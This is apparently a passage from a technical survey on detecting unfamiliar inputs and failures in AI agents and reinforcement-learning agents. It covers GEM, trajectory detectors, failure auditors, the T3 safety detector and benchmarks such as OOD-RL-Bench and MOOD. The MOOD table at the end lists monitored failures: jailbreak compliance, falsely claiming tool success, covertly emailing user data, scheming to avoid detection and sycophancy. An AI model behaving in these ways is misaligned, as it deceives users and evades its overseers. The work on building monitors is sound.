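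Perplexity also depends on the text that the model learned from, which differs from the builder's reference distribution. A refund request in Finnish may be routine for the shop and still have a high perplexity. One remedy fine-tunes a copy of the model on the reference data and scores the difference between the two models:

z = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

This method approximates the ratio that Li and colleagues showed matters, using the base model as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that running two models takes a lot of compute and that the method assumes the base model covers every anomaly.

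### Distances between activations

Mahalanobis distance works on the vector of activations at one layer as it does on a robot's state. This vector may contain thousands of numbers, and if the builder has fewer clean inputs than that, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the stabilising term λI is essential.

Sentence encoders, which turn a text into one vector called an embedding, offer the same option without access to the agent's weights. Ganguly and colleagues compared the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts with those of 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the mean gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. In their larger comparison, relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broader background distribution, scored only 0.56 to 0.65 on six sets of toxic comments.

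These embeddings each contain 1,024 numbers, and their distances from the mean closely matched those of random normal vectors. In that many dimensions, such vectors lie about 32 standard deviations from the mean, give or take 0.7, so almost no safe text is near the mean. A detector that alarms only at large distances would still score the mean as the most familiar point. Mahalanobis distance had the same flaw on the resting pendulum.

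### Output probabilities and stated confidence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. For a whole action, the builder can generate k candidate outputs with probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, divide each by their sum to get P̃ⱼ, and compute

H = −Σⱼ P̃ⱼ log P̃ⱼ

Three candidates with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and three equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1.10. Dividing the probabilities by their sum discards their overall size, so candidates with probabilities 0.009, 0.0005 and 0.0005 also have an entropy of 0.39. Top-k confidence, the largest Pⱼ, is 0.9 for the first set and 0.009 for the last. Both scores can overstate uncertainty when several outputs mean the same thing. For example, an agent that could tap either of two points on the same button may split its probability between them without being unsure what to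 do.

Plaut and colleagues tested how well chat models' probabilities predict their errors. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Most models were overconfident, with probabilities above 0.95 even where only 60% of their answers were right. More accurate models were no better calibrated; the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was only −0.07.

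The probabilities still helped rank answers. In an earlier version of the study with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues measured how often a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one (the AUROC). It ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, a weak model, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate one. Across the models, AUROC correlated with accuracy at 0.83.

A builder can therefore use the probabilities to decide when an agent should decline to act, but should not treat them as the actual chance of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining earns nothing. Taken at face value, a probability of 0.95 would give an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. If only 60% of answers with that probability are right, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the model should decline. Plaut and colleagues set the threshold for declining with just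 20 labelled questions, and this improved scores substantially whether a wrong answer lost 1 point or 2.

These results concern competence on ordinary questions, so they do not establish that the probabilities fall when an input is OOD. A multiple-choice answer is also a single letter, whereas an agent's action may take many tokens and have several correct forms. For longer outputs, *When are likely answers right?* reports that beam search and best-of-N, two methods that look for highly probable text, often produce text that is more probable but less correct. A threshold chosen under one generation method may therefore not suit another.

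A builder can also ask the model how sure it is, for example by requesting a number from 0 to 100 with each action. This works with any closed model. However, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots tend to express high confidence even when they are wrong, and therefore examines token probabilities as an alternative. An agent also produces this number with the same model and context it uses to choose the action, so a web page that misleads the agent can inflate its stated confidence.

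### GEM: distances for agents that use screens

Some agents operate a phone or computer through its graphical interface. At each step they receive a screenshot and an instruction, and return an action such as a tap or some typed text. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, built a detector that checks each pair of screenshot and instruction before the agent acts, and stops the task if the pair looks unfamiliar. It works as follows:

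1. For each of the k training pairs, take an embedding e from an encoder layer of the agent.
2. Average the embeddings to get the centroid μ, and compute each distance d = ‖e − μ‖.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the distances. This is a weighted sum of m bell curves, p(d) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(d | μⱼ, σⱼ²), where πⱼ is the weight of curve j.
4. Choose the m that minimises BIC(m) = −2 log Lₘ + m log k, where Lₘ is the likelihood of the distances under the fitted mixture. The second term penalises extra curves.
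5. For a new pair, compute d and raise an alarm if it lies outside every interval from μⱼ − 3σⱼ to μⱼ + 3σⱼ.

Suppose the fit gives two curves, centred at 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. GEM accepts distances from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 23. It flags a pair at distance 15, which falls between the two ranges, and a pair at distance 2, which falls below both. A single upper threshold of 23 would accept both pairs.

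The intervals solve the empty-centre problem, but reducing an embedding to one distance discards its direction. A new screen at distance 10 passes even if it lies on the opposite side of the centroid from every training screen. The test also ignores the weights πⱼ, so a broad curve fitted to a few outliers can produce a wide interval.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on AITZ, a dataset covering more than 70 Android apps. The ID cases came from the AITZ test set, and the OOD cases came from eight other datasets: four for smartphones, two for desktop computers and two for web browsers. They started with five existing detectors, including the TV score, which combines Mahalanobis distances across layers and tracks how they change from one layer to the next.

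| AUROC of existing detectors | Smartphone | Computer | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean, best layer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Distance from the mean, last layer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| TV score | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top-k confidence | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Output entropy | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID cases, even the best-layer detector missed 49% of the OOD cases on smartphones, 46% on computers and 32% in browsers. Wu and colleagues picked the best layer by its AUROC on validation data, and picking it this way requires OOD examples that a builder may not have. The ninth of the model's 28 layers was the best in four of the eight datasets.

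GEM reached 100% accuracy on five datasets, 99.4% on AndroidControl, 96.9% on ScreenSpot-Desktop and 89.5% on Omniact-Desktop. It added 0.05 seconds to a step that took 0.77 seconds. However, it missed about 44% of the OOD cases on Omniact-Desktop and about 46% on ScreenSpot-Desktop. These rates are calculated from the published figures, which fit together only if ID is the positive class. GEM's recall of 100% then means that it accepted every ID case, and its precision of 87.9% on Omniact-Desktop means that it also accepted about 14 OOD cases for every 100 ID cases. Those 14 errors are 10.5% of the test, so the test has about 32 OOD cases for every 100 ID cases. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Desktop is still high because very few of its cases are OOD.

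GEM's accuracy also depends heavily on the encoder. With embeddings from OS-Atlas, another model for screen agents, accuracy on smartphones fell to 33%, from 99.5% with Qwen2-VL-7B. It was 74% on computers and 83% in browsers. The accuracies and F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that Wu and colleagues published imply that GEM detected only about 6% of the OOD cases on smartphones and almost none in browsers. Browser accuracy was 83% only because about 83% of the test cases there were ID.

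The F1 scores are a poor basis for comparing GEM with the existing detectors. Top-k confidence and output entropy have identical accuracies on all eight datasets but different precision and recall. On AndroidControl, the numbers agree only if the table counts OOD as positive for top-k confidence and ID as positive for entropy.

### Incompetence or a new data source?

In Wu and colleagues' tests of GEM, every OOD case comes from a different dataset than the in-distribution cases. Datasets differ in their apps, screen size, language and phrasing of instructions, so a detector could separate them perfectly on such features without any information about what the agent can do. The tests therefore don't establish that GEM detects tasks beyond the agent's abilities, as Wu and colleagues intend, or that its distances reflect the agent's capability boundary, as they describe.

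The results on AITZ itself count against treating distance from the centroid as a sign that the agent is less capable. The agent's success rate generally rose with distance, apart from a slight dip at middle distances. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model confuses distant examples with others less often and so learns them better. GEM also accepted every AITZ test case, so it flagged none of the agent's mistakes on them.

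The datasets also leave out one of the dangers that motivated the work, that an agent may receive a request for a function its device lacks. Wu and colleagues use desktop and browser screenshots as a substitute for this case. A request for a missing function on a familiar phone would come with a familiar screenshot, so it should be considerably harder to detect.

OS-Atlas offers some support for the opposite view. Its pretraining included most of the smartphone test sets, which Wu and colleagues give as the reason for the low score. If the model could already handle those screens, a detector of incompetence should have raised few alarms. But this doesn't explain the browser results. LLaVA-1.5 scored much like OS-Atlas on all three platforms (29%, 72% and 83%), though Wu and colleagues attribute its failure to coarse image features. The simpler explanation is that neither encoder separates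 the datasets by distance.

*GEM* contains no experiment that distinguishes the two readings. Handing flagged steps to a stronger model raised the share of correct steps, but a stronger model might have helped on unflagged steps too. A direct test would compare alarm rates for correct and incorrect steps within one dataset. Another would withhold some AITZ apps from training and use them as the OOD cases, keeping the phone, screen size and instruction style the same. Until someone runs such tests, GEM is best treated as a detector of unfamiliar data sources.

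### Reading whole runs

An agent can go wrong through a sequence of individually ordinary steps. The simplest way to score a sequence is to average the embeddings of its steps, but this dilutes an anomaly just as perplexity does. If the embedding of one of ten steps moves a distance of 1 from its usual position, the average moves by 0.1.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) measured the effect on plans written by language-model agents. GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into valid plans, such as closing the music app halfway through a task that looks up new songs. Three standard detectors that used the averaged embeddings reached F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69, with anomalies as the positive class. The test contained 836 altered plans and 1,000 valid ones, so flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors.

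Advani's own model reads the steps in order with a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary vector after each step. Training minimises

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction

The contrastive term pulls the summary of a plan towards the embedding of its task and pushes it away from those of other tasks. The reconstruction term trains the network to rebuild the steps from the summary. The model reached an F1 of 0.82 when trained with only the contrastive term, 0.75 with only the reconstruction term, and 0.92 with both. It takes 32 milliseconds per plan, while the fastest language model that Advani used as a judge took 557. Another judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 than the trained model, at 0.95.

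The inserted steps make the altered plans longer, so a detector could improve its score somewhat by picking up on length alone. Advani also found that the model's precision fell on plans of more than ten steps, because the summary vector has a fixed size. The model caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections of failed runs. Those collections contain no successful runs, so they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

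*TraceAegis* (2025) uses tool-call logs from normal runs to derive rules about the order of calls and how their contents should relate, then flags runs that break them. For example, a rule that an order lookup must precede a refund would catch the shop agent issuing a refund before looking up the order. The rules are easy to inspect, and the method needs no access to the model, but an agent with many legitimate ways to do a task will break the rules more often.

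General-purpose language models could also do this job, since they can read a log directly. *TrajAD* reports that they are poor at telling anomalous runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for the task is better at detecting a fault and locating the faulty step. The judges in Advani's test did well, though, perhaps because a wrong step is easier to spot in a short plan than among long tool results.

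### Predicting failure during a run

*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, predicting whether a team of agents will fail. Its auditor is a language model, such as Qwen3-8B, with frozen original weights and a small set of added trainable weights. It reads the steps completed so far and gives a failure score between 0 and 1. Unlike the novelty detectors, it learns from runs that people or programs have labelled as successes or failures.

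Such labels are expensive, and editing old runs to obtain more is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues changed one action or tool result in failed runs and let the agents continue, 85.7% of the checked continuations succeeded, so the old label no longer applied. They left the records unchanged and made the examples harder inside the auditor instead. In each training round, they look for a small change V to some of its weights that increases the prediction error L:

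V* = argmax L(Θ, V), with limits on the size and rank of V

They then adjust the trainable weights Θ to reduce L(Θ, V*), and remove V* before deploying the auditor. The method reached over 90% weighted accuracy on two benchmarks, AFTRAJ-2K and StepShield, and beat the strongest earlier auditor by up to 11 percentage points.

This auditor comes closer to the competence definition of OOD than GEM does, because its training labels are based on whether the task succeeded. However, every partial record of a failed run is labeled "failure", even if it ends before anything went wrong, so a high score early in a run may only mean that the task is hard. The auditor may also give a low score to a kind of failure that was absent from its training runs. A novelty detector can run alongside it to cover that case.

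### Safety as typicality

Ganguly and colleagues apply OOD detection to harmful text with a detector called T3. Most guard models, which label text safe or unsafe, learn from examples of harm, but T3 learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them, and treats any sufficiently unusual text as a threat. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attackers keep inventing new kinds of harmful prompt while safe use stays relatively stable, and that an adversarial prompt has to depart from natural language to work.

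T3 passes each prompt through three sentence encoders and computes four features from each. Two features record whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe example and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. The other two record whether any safe examples lie closer to the prompt than its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts, and what share of the safe examples do. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples, turns the twelve features into a score. Because some features use the other test prompts, a prompt's score depends on its batch, so an agent that handles one request at a time would need a stored batch for comparison.

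On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, the version of T3 with the support vector machine had a false-positive rate of 2.0% when catching 95% of the harmful texts. This is about 26 times lower than the 51.7% rate of Google's Perspective API. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction because they compare T3 with DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline although its rate was higher than Perspective's. Perspective also did slightly better than T3 on CivilComments, a set of online comments.

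T3 performed much worse on some sets of harmful requests:

| AUROC | OffensEval | AdvBench | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| DuoGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The safe prompts come from collections of chatbot instructions, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. T3 may do well on OffensEval partly because posts differ from instructions, and GEM's datasets have the same problem. Some attacks are atypical, but a harmful request can also be a short, polite question in ordinary English, and the XSTest result suggests that checking for typicality gives little protection against such requests.

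A typicality detector can check whether requests to an agent are within its scope. A shop can collect a few hundred of its own requests, and T3 worked well on most benchmarks with just 500 safe examples. An alarm would then mean that a request is unlike the shop's usual requests, which is useful to know even if the request is harmless. The shop would still need a guard model for harmful requests that look routine.

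### Matching detectors to access and labels

A builder with a closed model and only clean runs can begin with embeddings of the instructions and tool results, plus rules on the order of tool calls. If the builder has access to the weights, distances computed on activations from several layers are worth comparing, since the last layer did poorly in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Output probabilities are easy to record where they are available, and a few labelled examples are enough to set a threshold for declining to act. A failure predictor becomes practical once the builder has many labelled failures.

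Scores for single fields or steps should stay separate from the average over a run, which can hide one strange value. When an action, such as a refund, can do damage outside the conversation, checking its actual effect may be more useful than adding another score on the text.

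## Building a test set for reinforcement learning agents

Real faults are rare, and few have a recorded start time, so researchers test detectors for reinforcement learning agents by adding disturbances to simulated runs. A detector's score can change considerably depending on which disturbances they choose and which steps they label as anomalous.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the policy.** Train the agent, save it, and use the same saved copy in every run. If the agent kept learning, a change in the data could come from the agent instead of the fault.
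2. **Collect clean runs.** Keep the runs that train a detector apart from those that set its threshold and those that test it. In their comparison of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues recorded 90 clean runs per policy: 30 to fit the detectors, 20 to learn how scores normally change during a run, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing.
3. **Choose the channel to disturb.** A fault can affect the sensors, the actions, the dynamics or the timing of the data.
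4. **Set the onset and the size.** The onset is the step at which the fault begins.
5. **Run the policy with the anomaly injector,** the part of the benchmark that introduces the fault. Record the action that the policy commanded and, separately, the action that the environment carried out.
6. **Label the steps.** Those before the onset are ID and those from the onset onwards are OOD.

The size of each fault is hard to choose. A tiny fault may leave the data almost unchanged, while a huge one crashes the agent at once, which is obvious without a detector. Different kinds of fault also have no common unit of size, so 10% more gravity and 10% more sensor noise are not comparable. A builder who adjusts the sizes after seeing the detectors' scores can easily favour one detector without meaning to.

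The labels record when the tester intervened, which may differ from when the data changed. If an engine sticks in the setting that the policy chose, the step is physically normal but has an OOD label. If the chosen and executed actions are both recorded, a builder can add a second label for the steps on which the fault had an effect.

### Two benchmarks from 2021

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the environment for whole episodes. They used CartPole, the video game Pong, and a pendulum that the agent swings upright. In CartPole they varied five physical quantities, such as gravity and pole length, giving each 18 new values from a tenth to ten times normal. For the pendulum, the values ran from a twentieth to twenty times normal. In Pong, which the agent played from images, they blurred the images,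 made them blocky or added one of two kinds of noise. Together, these changes produced 150 variants.

They then ran the trained agents on the variants and tested detectors only on those where the agent failed. An alarm would therefore have been useful in every OOD case, which brings the test close to the competence definition of OOD. However, this also excluded every variant the agent could handle, so the benchmark can't measure how often a detector interrupts an agent that is coping well. Repeating the procedure with a new policy would also produce a different test set, because that policy would fail on different variants.

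The detectors measured disagreement among the members of an ensemble, or among copies of a single network with random units (Monte Carlo dropout) or connections (DropConnect) switched off. The main results are from each detector's best trial, which overstates how well the detectors typically performed. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its five trials averaged 0.883. With gravity at eight times normal, DropConnect's best AUROC was 0.992, but its average was 0.824 and its worst was 0.693.

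Stronger disturbances were not always easier to detect. In Pong, the ensemble's best score rose from 0.647 to 0.831 as the random noise increased, but it fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as the blur increased. Because the change in each variant was present from the start of the episode, the benchmark could not measure how quickly a detector flags a change.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, introduced the fault at a random moment during the run and kept it until the end. They covered seven environments, including LunarLander and four simulated robots. For each one they recorded 10,000 clean runs, plus 1,000 disturbed runs for each of eight faults:

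| Sensor faults | Dynamics faults |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Wind from the left |
| Readings stuck at zero | Wind from the right |
| Readings multiplied by a constant | Changed gravity |
| Noise that grows over time | Changed parts, such as weaker engines |

They fed the false sensor readings to the policy, so the agent reacted to them. They also avoided faults that made the agent fall or crash soon after they began, since such failures are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. A sensor fault affected at most 20% of the readings. They kept gravity for the four robots between the normal 9.8 and 10.5, an increase of at most 7%, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro went up to ten times normal in CartPole. Because the range starts at the normal value, a run with gravity of 9.81 would count as anomalous although almost nothing had changed.

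Danesh and Fern tested four detectors that predict the next observation from earlier ones and use the prediction error as the anomaly score. The AUROC, averaged over the four, was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics faults, depending on the environment. The detectors were therefore weaker on the more harmful faults, since in six of the seven environments every dynamics fault reduced the agent's reward more than any sensor fault did. They raised alarms about five to seven steps after a fault began, but also on 9% to 18% of steps without a fault, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use.

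The best prediction distance depended on the fault. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made a slowly drifting sensor easier to detect, because the small errors had time to grow, but it made a dead sensor harder to detect. A benchmark with only one of these faults would have made a single prediction distance look best for every fault.

Danesh and Fern used one size, or one narrow range of sizes, for each fault in each environment. Their stored runs contain observations but no actions, so testing a detector that needs the agent's actions requires new runs. Later test sets added actuator faults and, in the DEXTER scenarios, noise correlated over time.

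### OOD-RL-Bench

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench, a software framework for building such tests. It separates the detectors from the simulator, so a builder can add a new detector or injector without changing the rest of the program. Each detector receives a recorded run and returns one score per step.

The published demonstration uses LunarLander. Its eight state variables give the lander's position and velocity in two directions, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The agent can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. Its policy earned an average reward of about 230 over 30 episodes, which counts as solving the task.

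The detectors are trained on 30 clean runs and tested on 20 disturbed runs for each of nine injectors. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and in disturbed runs the fault always begins at step 166. The eight detectors are Mahalanobis distance, KDE, an autoencoder, ensemble disagreement, PEDM, CUSUM, a detector that scores simple statistics over a window of recent readings, and Lyapunov divergence, which estimates how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart.

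### Stored and live faults

Five of the nine injectors change the saved readings from a clean flight after the policy has completed it. The clean and disturbed versions therefore differ only in the fault, which makes the comparison very precise.

Editing a stored clean run doesn't work for faults in the actions or the dynamics. Suppose a lander starts at a height of 10.00 and falls by 0.10 at each step, so its recorded heights are 10.00, 9.90 and 9.80. If a fault multiplies every movement by 2.2, the lander is at 9.78 after one step instead of 9.90. The policy receives this new height and may fire the main engine earlier than in the clean flight, which would change every later state. The stored run contains only the actions the policy chose along the original path, so editing it can't reproduce the faulty flight.

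The same applies to a stuck engine. A tester could change the stored actions to show the left engine firing at every step, but the stored states would still be those the lander reached with working engines. Mittag and colleagues therefore apply the other four faults while the policy is flying. They also record a clean flight with the same random seed, to compare each disturbed step with the clean step at the same time.

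Stored faults have a weakness too, because the policy never receives the false readings. If a real lander's height sensor read too low, the agent would brake too early. With a stored fault, it lands normally and only the record is wrong. This is realistic when a fault affects the detector's copy of the data, such as a bad radio link between the craft and a ground monitor. For a fault in the agent's own sensors, Danesh and Fern's live method is more realistic.

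### Results for each injector

Every injector has a severity σ between 0 and 1. The table gives the best of the eight detectors for each fault:

| Fault | Change after the onset | Applied | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random noise on all eight readings | Stored | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Correlation break | The values of some readings change places in time | Stored | Window statistics | 0.999 |
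| Sensor dropout | Each reading falls to zero with probability 0.8σ | Stored | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift by 2σ standard deviations and vary more | Stored | KDE | 0.997 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every movement is 1 + 1.5σ times as large | Live | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | The engines repeat an old action with probability σ | Live | KDE | 0.919 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow to 1 + 1.5σ times normal over 200 steps | Live | PEDM | 0.869 |
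| Observation delay | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | Stored | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Dynamics scaling, but only when the policy commands the main engine | Live | PEDM | 0.636 |

The best detector for each row is known only after the test, so a builder who must choose one beforehand should expect somewhat lower scores. PEDM had the highest average over the nine faults, at 0.874, followed by the window statistics at 0.839. CUSUM averaged 0.495, which is no better than chance.

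Four faults, all of them stored faults, have a best score of 0.997 or more. They are useful for checking that a new detector works at all, but they leave almost no room for it to score higher than an existing one. The three stored faults that change every reading or set readings to zero produce values the lander would hardly ever reach in flight, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a detector would catch subtler sensor problems.

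KDE's score for the stuck actuator also needs careful interpretation. The fault soon pushes the lander into unusual states, which KDE detects. Mittag and colleagues caution that detecting them doesn't identify the engine as the cause. Wind that pushed the lander into the same states would produce the same alarm.

### Why two faults are hard to detect

When observations arrive late, the readings jump back once when the delay starts, then continue in exactly the same order as in the clean flight. In the later comparison by Mittag and colleagues, three state detectors (Mahalanobis distance, KDE and an autoencoder) all scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on this fault in LunarLander.

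Only the action gives a lasting sign of the delay. With a delay of eight steps, the record for step 300 pairs that step's action with the movement from step 292. A forward model such as PEDM can detect the mismatch only if the policy chose different actions at those two steps.

Injecting the delay into stored data probably makes this fault harder to detect than it would be in practice. A live agent with late readings would steer by old information and might overcorrect until it swung from side to side, which a state detector could detect. The score of 0.697 therefore applies only to a delay in the recorded data, and a delay in the readings the agent acts on still needs a live test.

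For action-conditioned dynamics, the labels may explain much of the low score. The fault acts only on steps when the policy commands the main engine, but every step after the onset counts as anomalous. Suppose the main engine accounts for a fraction f of those steps. A detector that recognised every affected step, and gave all other steps ordinary scores, would reach

AUROC = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2

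If f were 0.27, a detector with no errors on the affected steps would score only 0.635, almost the same as PEDM. This calculation is simplified, since PEDM does make errors and the altered flight can also make later steps unusual. *OOD-RL-Bench* doesn't report how often the policy used the main engine. But in their later work, Mittag and colleagues dropped this fault from LunarLander because, for at least one policy, the action that triggered it made up less than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps.

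A builder can avoid the problem by also computing the AUROC on only the steps where the fault acts. The same approach would help with gradual drift. With σ = 0.8, movements are 2.2 times normal at the end of the ramp but only 1.06 times normal ten steps after onset, and both have the same label.

### More environments and policies

The scores in the table come from one environment, one policy and eight state variables. Another policy might fly differently and make some faults easier or harder to detect, which we can't learn from twenty runs of the same policy. Because the onset is fixed, the test set also has no faults in the first third of a run. A fault may matter most during an agent's take-off or its first contact with an object.

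The later comparison by Mittag and colleagues removes some of these limits. It covers six environments with ten policies each, and treats each policy as one independent repetition of the experiment. Runs of the same policy behave similarly, so counting every run as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. The onset is still fixed at one third of the maximum length.

Mittag and colleagues also set the fault severities before they ran any detector. For each fault and environment, they tried a range of severities from 20 starting positions and measured the effect, for example as the distance between the disturbed states and those of the matching clean run. They then picked five severities that produced about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect. This prevents the builder from choosing severities that suit a favourite detector, but it doesn't make the faults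 comparable, since 40% of the largest effect from delay may be far more or less serious than 40% of the largest effect from noise.

Mittag and colleagues excluded a fault if its effect shrank as the severity rose, if it didn't produce five distinct levels, or if it made the simulator unstable. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only noise, dropout, regime switch and the stuck actuator passed in all six environments. They originally required six faults per environment, but lowered the number to four after seeing which ones passed and before testing any detector.

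Observation delay failed in Acrobot and the three walking or running robots because longer delays had a smaller effect. A likely reason is that these bodies move in cycles. If a robot repeats its stride every ten steps, a reading that is ten steps old looks almost current, while one that is five steps old shows the opposite leg in front. Excluding these cases makes the test cleaner, but real walking robots also experience network delays, and the benchmark now has no results for delays in such robots.

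ACTI, the newer detector, scored about 0.68 in LunarLander and Breakout, where the delay passed, which was no better than PEDM had done in the first benchmark. Results varied more for action-conditioned dynamics. ACTI reached about 0.90 in Breakout, where PEDM scored 0.60, but no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot. Because this fault is harder to detect in some environments than in others, a builder should test it on the actual agent.

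Breakout was the only game with images. Its frames are grids of 10 by 10 cells, and the benchmark uses a fixed random formula to convert each stack of four frames into 128 numbers before passing them to the detectors. The results show that these detectors can work on compressed images, but they give little evidence of how well the detectors would work on camera pictures with shadows, reflections and moving people.

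### Images and robots

Researchers who study how agents adapt to new surroundings have already built many visual shifts. *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether agents can keep working in versions of common control tasks with a video background, a moving camera, randomly coloured objects, or a mask that hides a quarter of each image. A builder could turn these tasks into a detection test by recording clean runs, switching on the change partway through a run, and labelling each step as clean or shifted. The test would cover only sensory shifts, because the physics stays the same.

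*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) applies a physical disturbance to an agent that sees only images. The agent, trained with DreamerV3, has a model that predicts future images, and the detector compares these with the real ones. When a force pushed the agent's lander to the upper right, the model still predicted a normal descent, so the difference was obvious. As the model received new images, its predictions gradually began to match them again. A benchmark with brief faults like this needs to label when the OOD period ends as well as when it starts. If every later step were labeled OOD, a detector whose score correctly returned to normal would lose points.

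Researchers working on physical robots more often try to predict whether the task will fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor set up using only successful runs and a description of the task. Sentinel checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. The second check is for robots that follow a consistent plan but make no progress.

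*SAFECAST* (2026) tests failure detectors for robots that follow written instructions by changing the images, the instructions or both. The detector reads the hidden activations of the robot's policy. Training it in simulation and setting its threshold on physical runs gave better results than the more expensive option of training it on physical runs. This suggests that builders with little robot time are better off using it for calibration and testing.

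On a physical robot, it is easier to label whether a run failed than exactly when a shift began, since an observer only has to check whether the task succeeded. But scores based on failure labels can't be compared with those from OOD-RL-Bench. If a detector raises an alarm under strange lighting and the robot still completes its task, a failure test counts the alarm as false, while a shift test counts it as correct. A builder who records both the shift and the outcome of each run can compute either score from the same data and see how many alarms came from changes the robot could handle.

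## Building a test set for language-model agents

Nobody outside the company that built a large language model can be certain that a test case is new to it. The company trains the model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then on examples of following instructions and avoiding harm (post-training), and often publishes neither collection. By contrast, a researcher who trains a simulated lander knows which flights it learned from, and therefore knows that a change in gravity is new to it. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that tests of large language models are subject to data leakage, meaning that the model may have already seen the test material. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) add that it is unclear how to measure an example's distance from a training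 distribution. They used an artificial logic puzzle instead of ordinary language tasks.

A good test case also goes out of date. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that once researchers publish a new kind of failure, developers will probably train it out of the next generation of models.

### Declaring a reference distribution

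The easiest way around the problem is to label some data as familiar and other data as unfamiliar, whatever the model saw in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used online comments as the familiar data, maths and programming problems as the far cases, and film reviews and another set of toxic text as the near cases. They had a language model write artificial OOD examples and trained a detector on those. When the detector accepted 95% of the familiar comments, it missed none of the far cases and 10% to 13% of the near ones.

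The detector did much worse when the familiar and unfamiliar data came from the same dataset. Abbas and colleagues treated one category of harmful conversation from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, as familiar and other categories as near cases. The detector missed 56% of one group of near cases and 66% of another. Even a detector trained on real examples of those groups missed 22% and 51%. Some of the success on other pairs of datasets may therefore come from differences between the datasets, as with GEM.

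A declared reference distribution is enough to tell a shop whether a request resembles its usual ones. It can't show how well a detector or guard model performs on a kind of failure missing from its training, because failures outside the reference distribution may still have been in the training data. To test that, researchers have to control the training data.

### MOOD: withholding failures from training

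Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD) for monitors, which are programs that read a model's conversations and flag bad behaviour. A monitor tested on MOOD may use only a pretrained model and MOOD's training set, which leaves out seven known kinds of failure.

The training set includes 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to chatbots, and had a language model write responses with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each response actually was. Another 533,620 examples teach general instruction following. The seven failures appear only in the test sets:

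| Failure | What the assistant does | Test conversations | Matches in the labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in a cipher | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed tool call worked, or uses a tool that doesn't exist | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly makes an unrelated call, such as emailing the user's data to someone | 1,488 | 0.7% |
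| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 0.3% |
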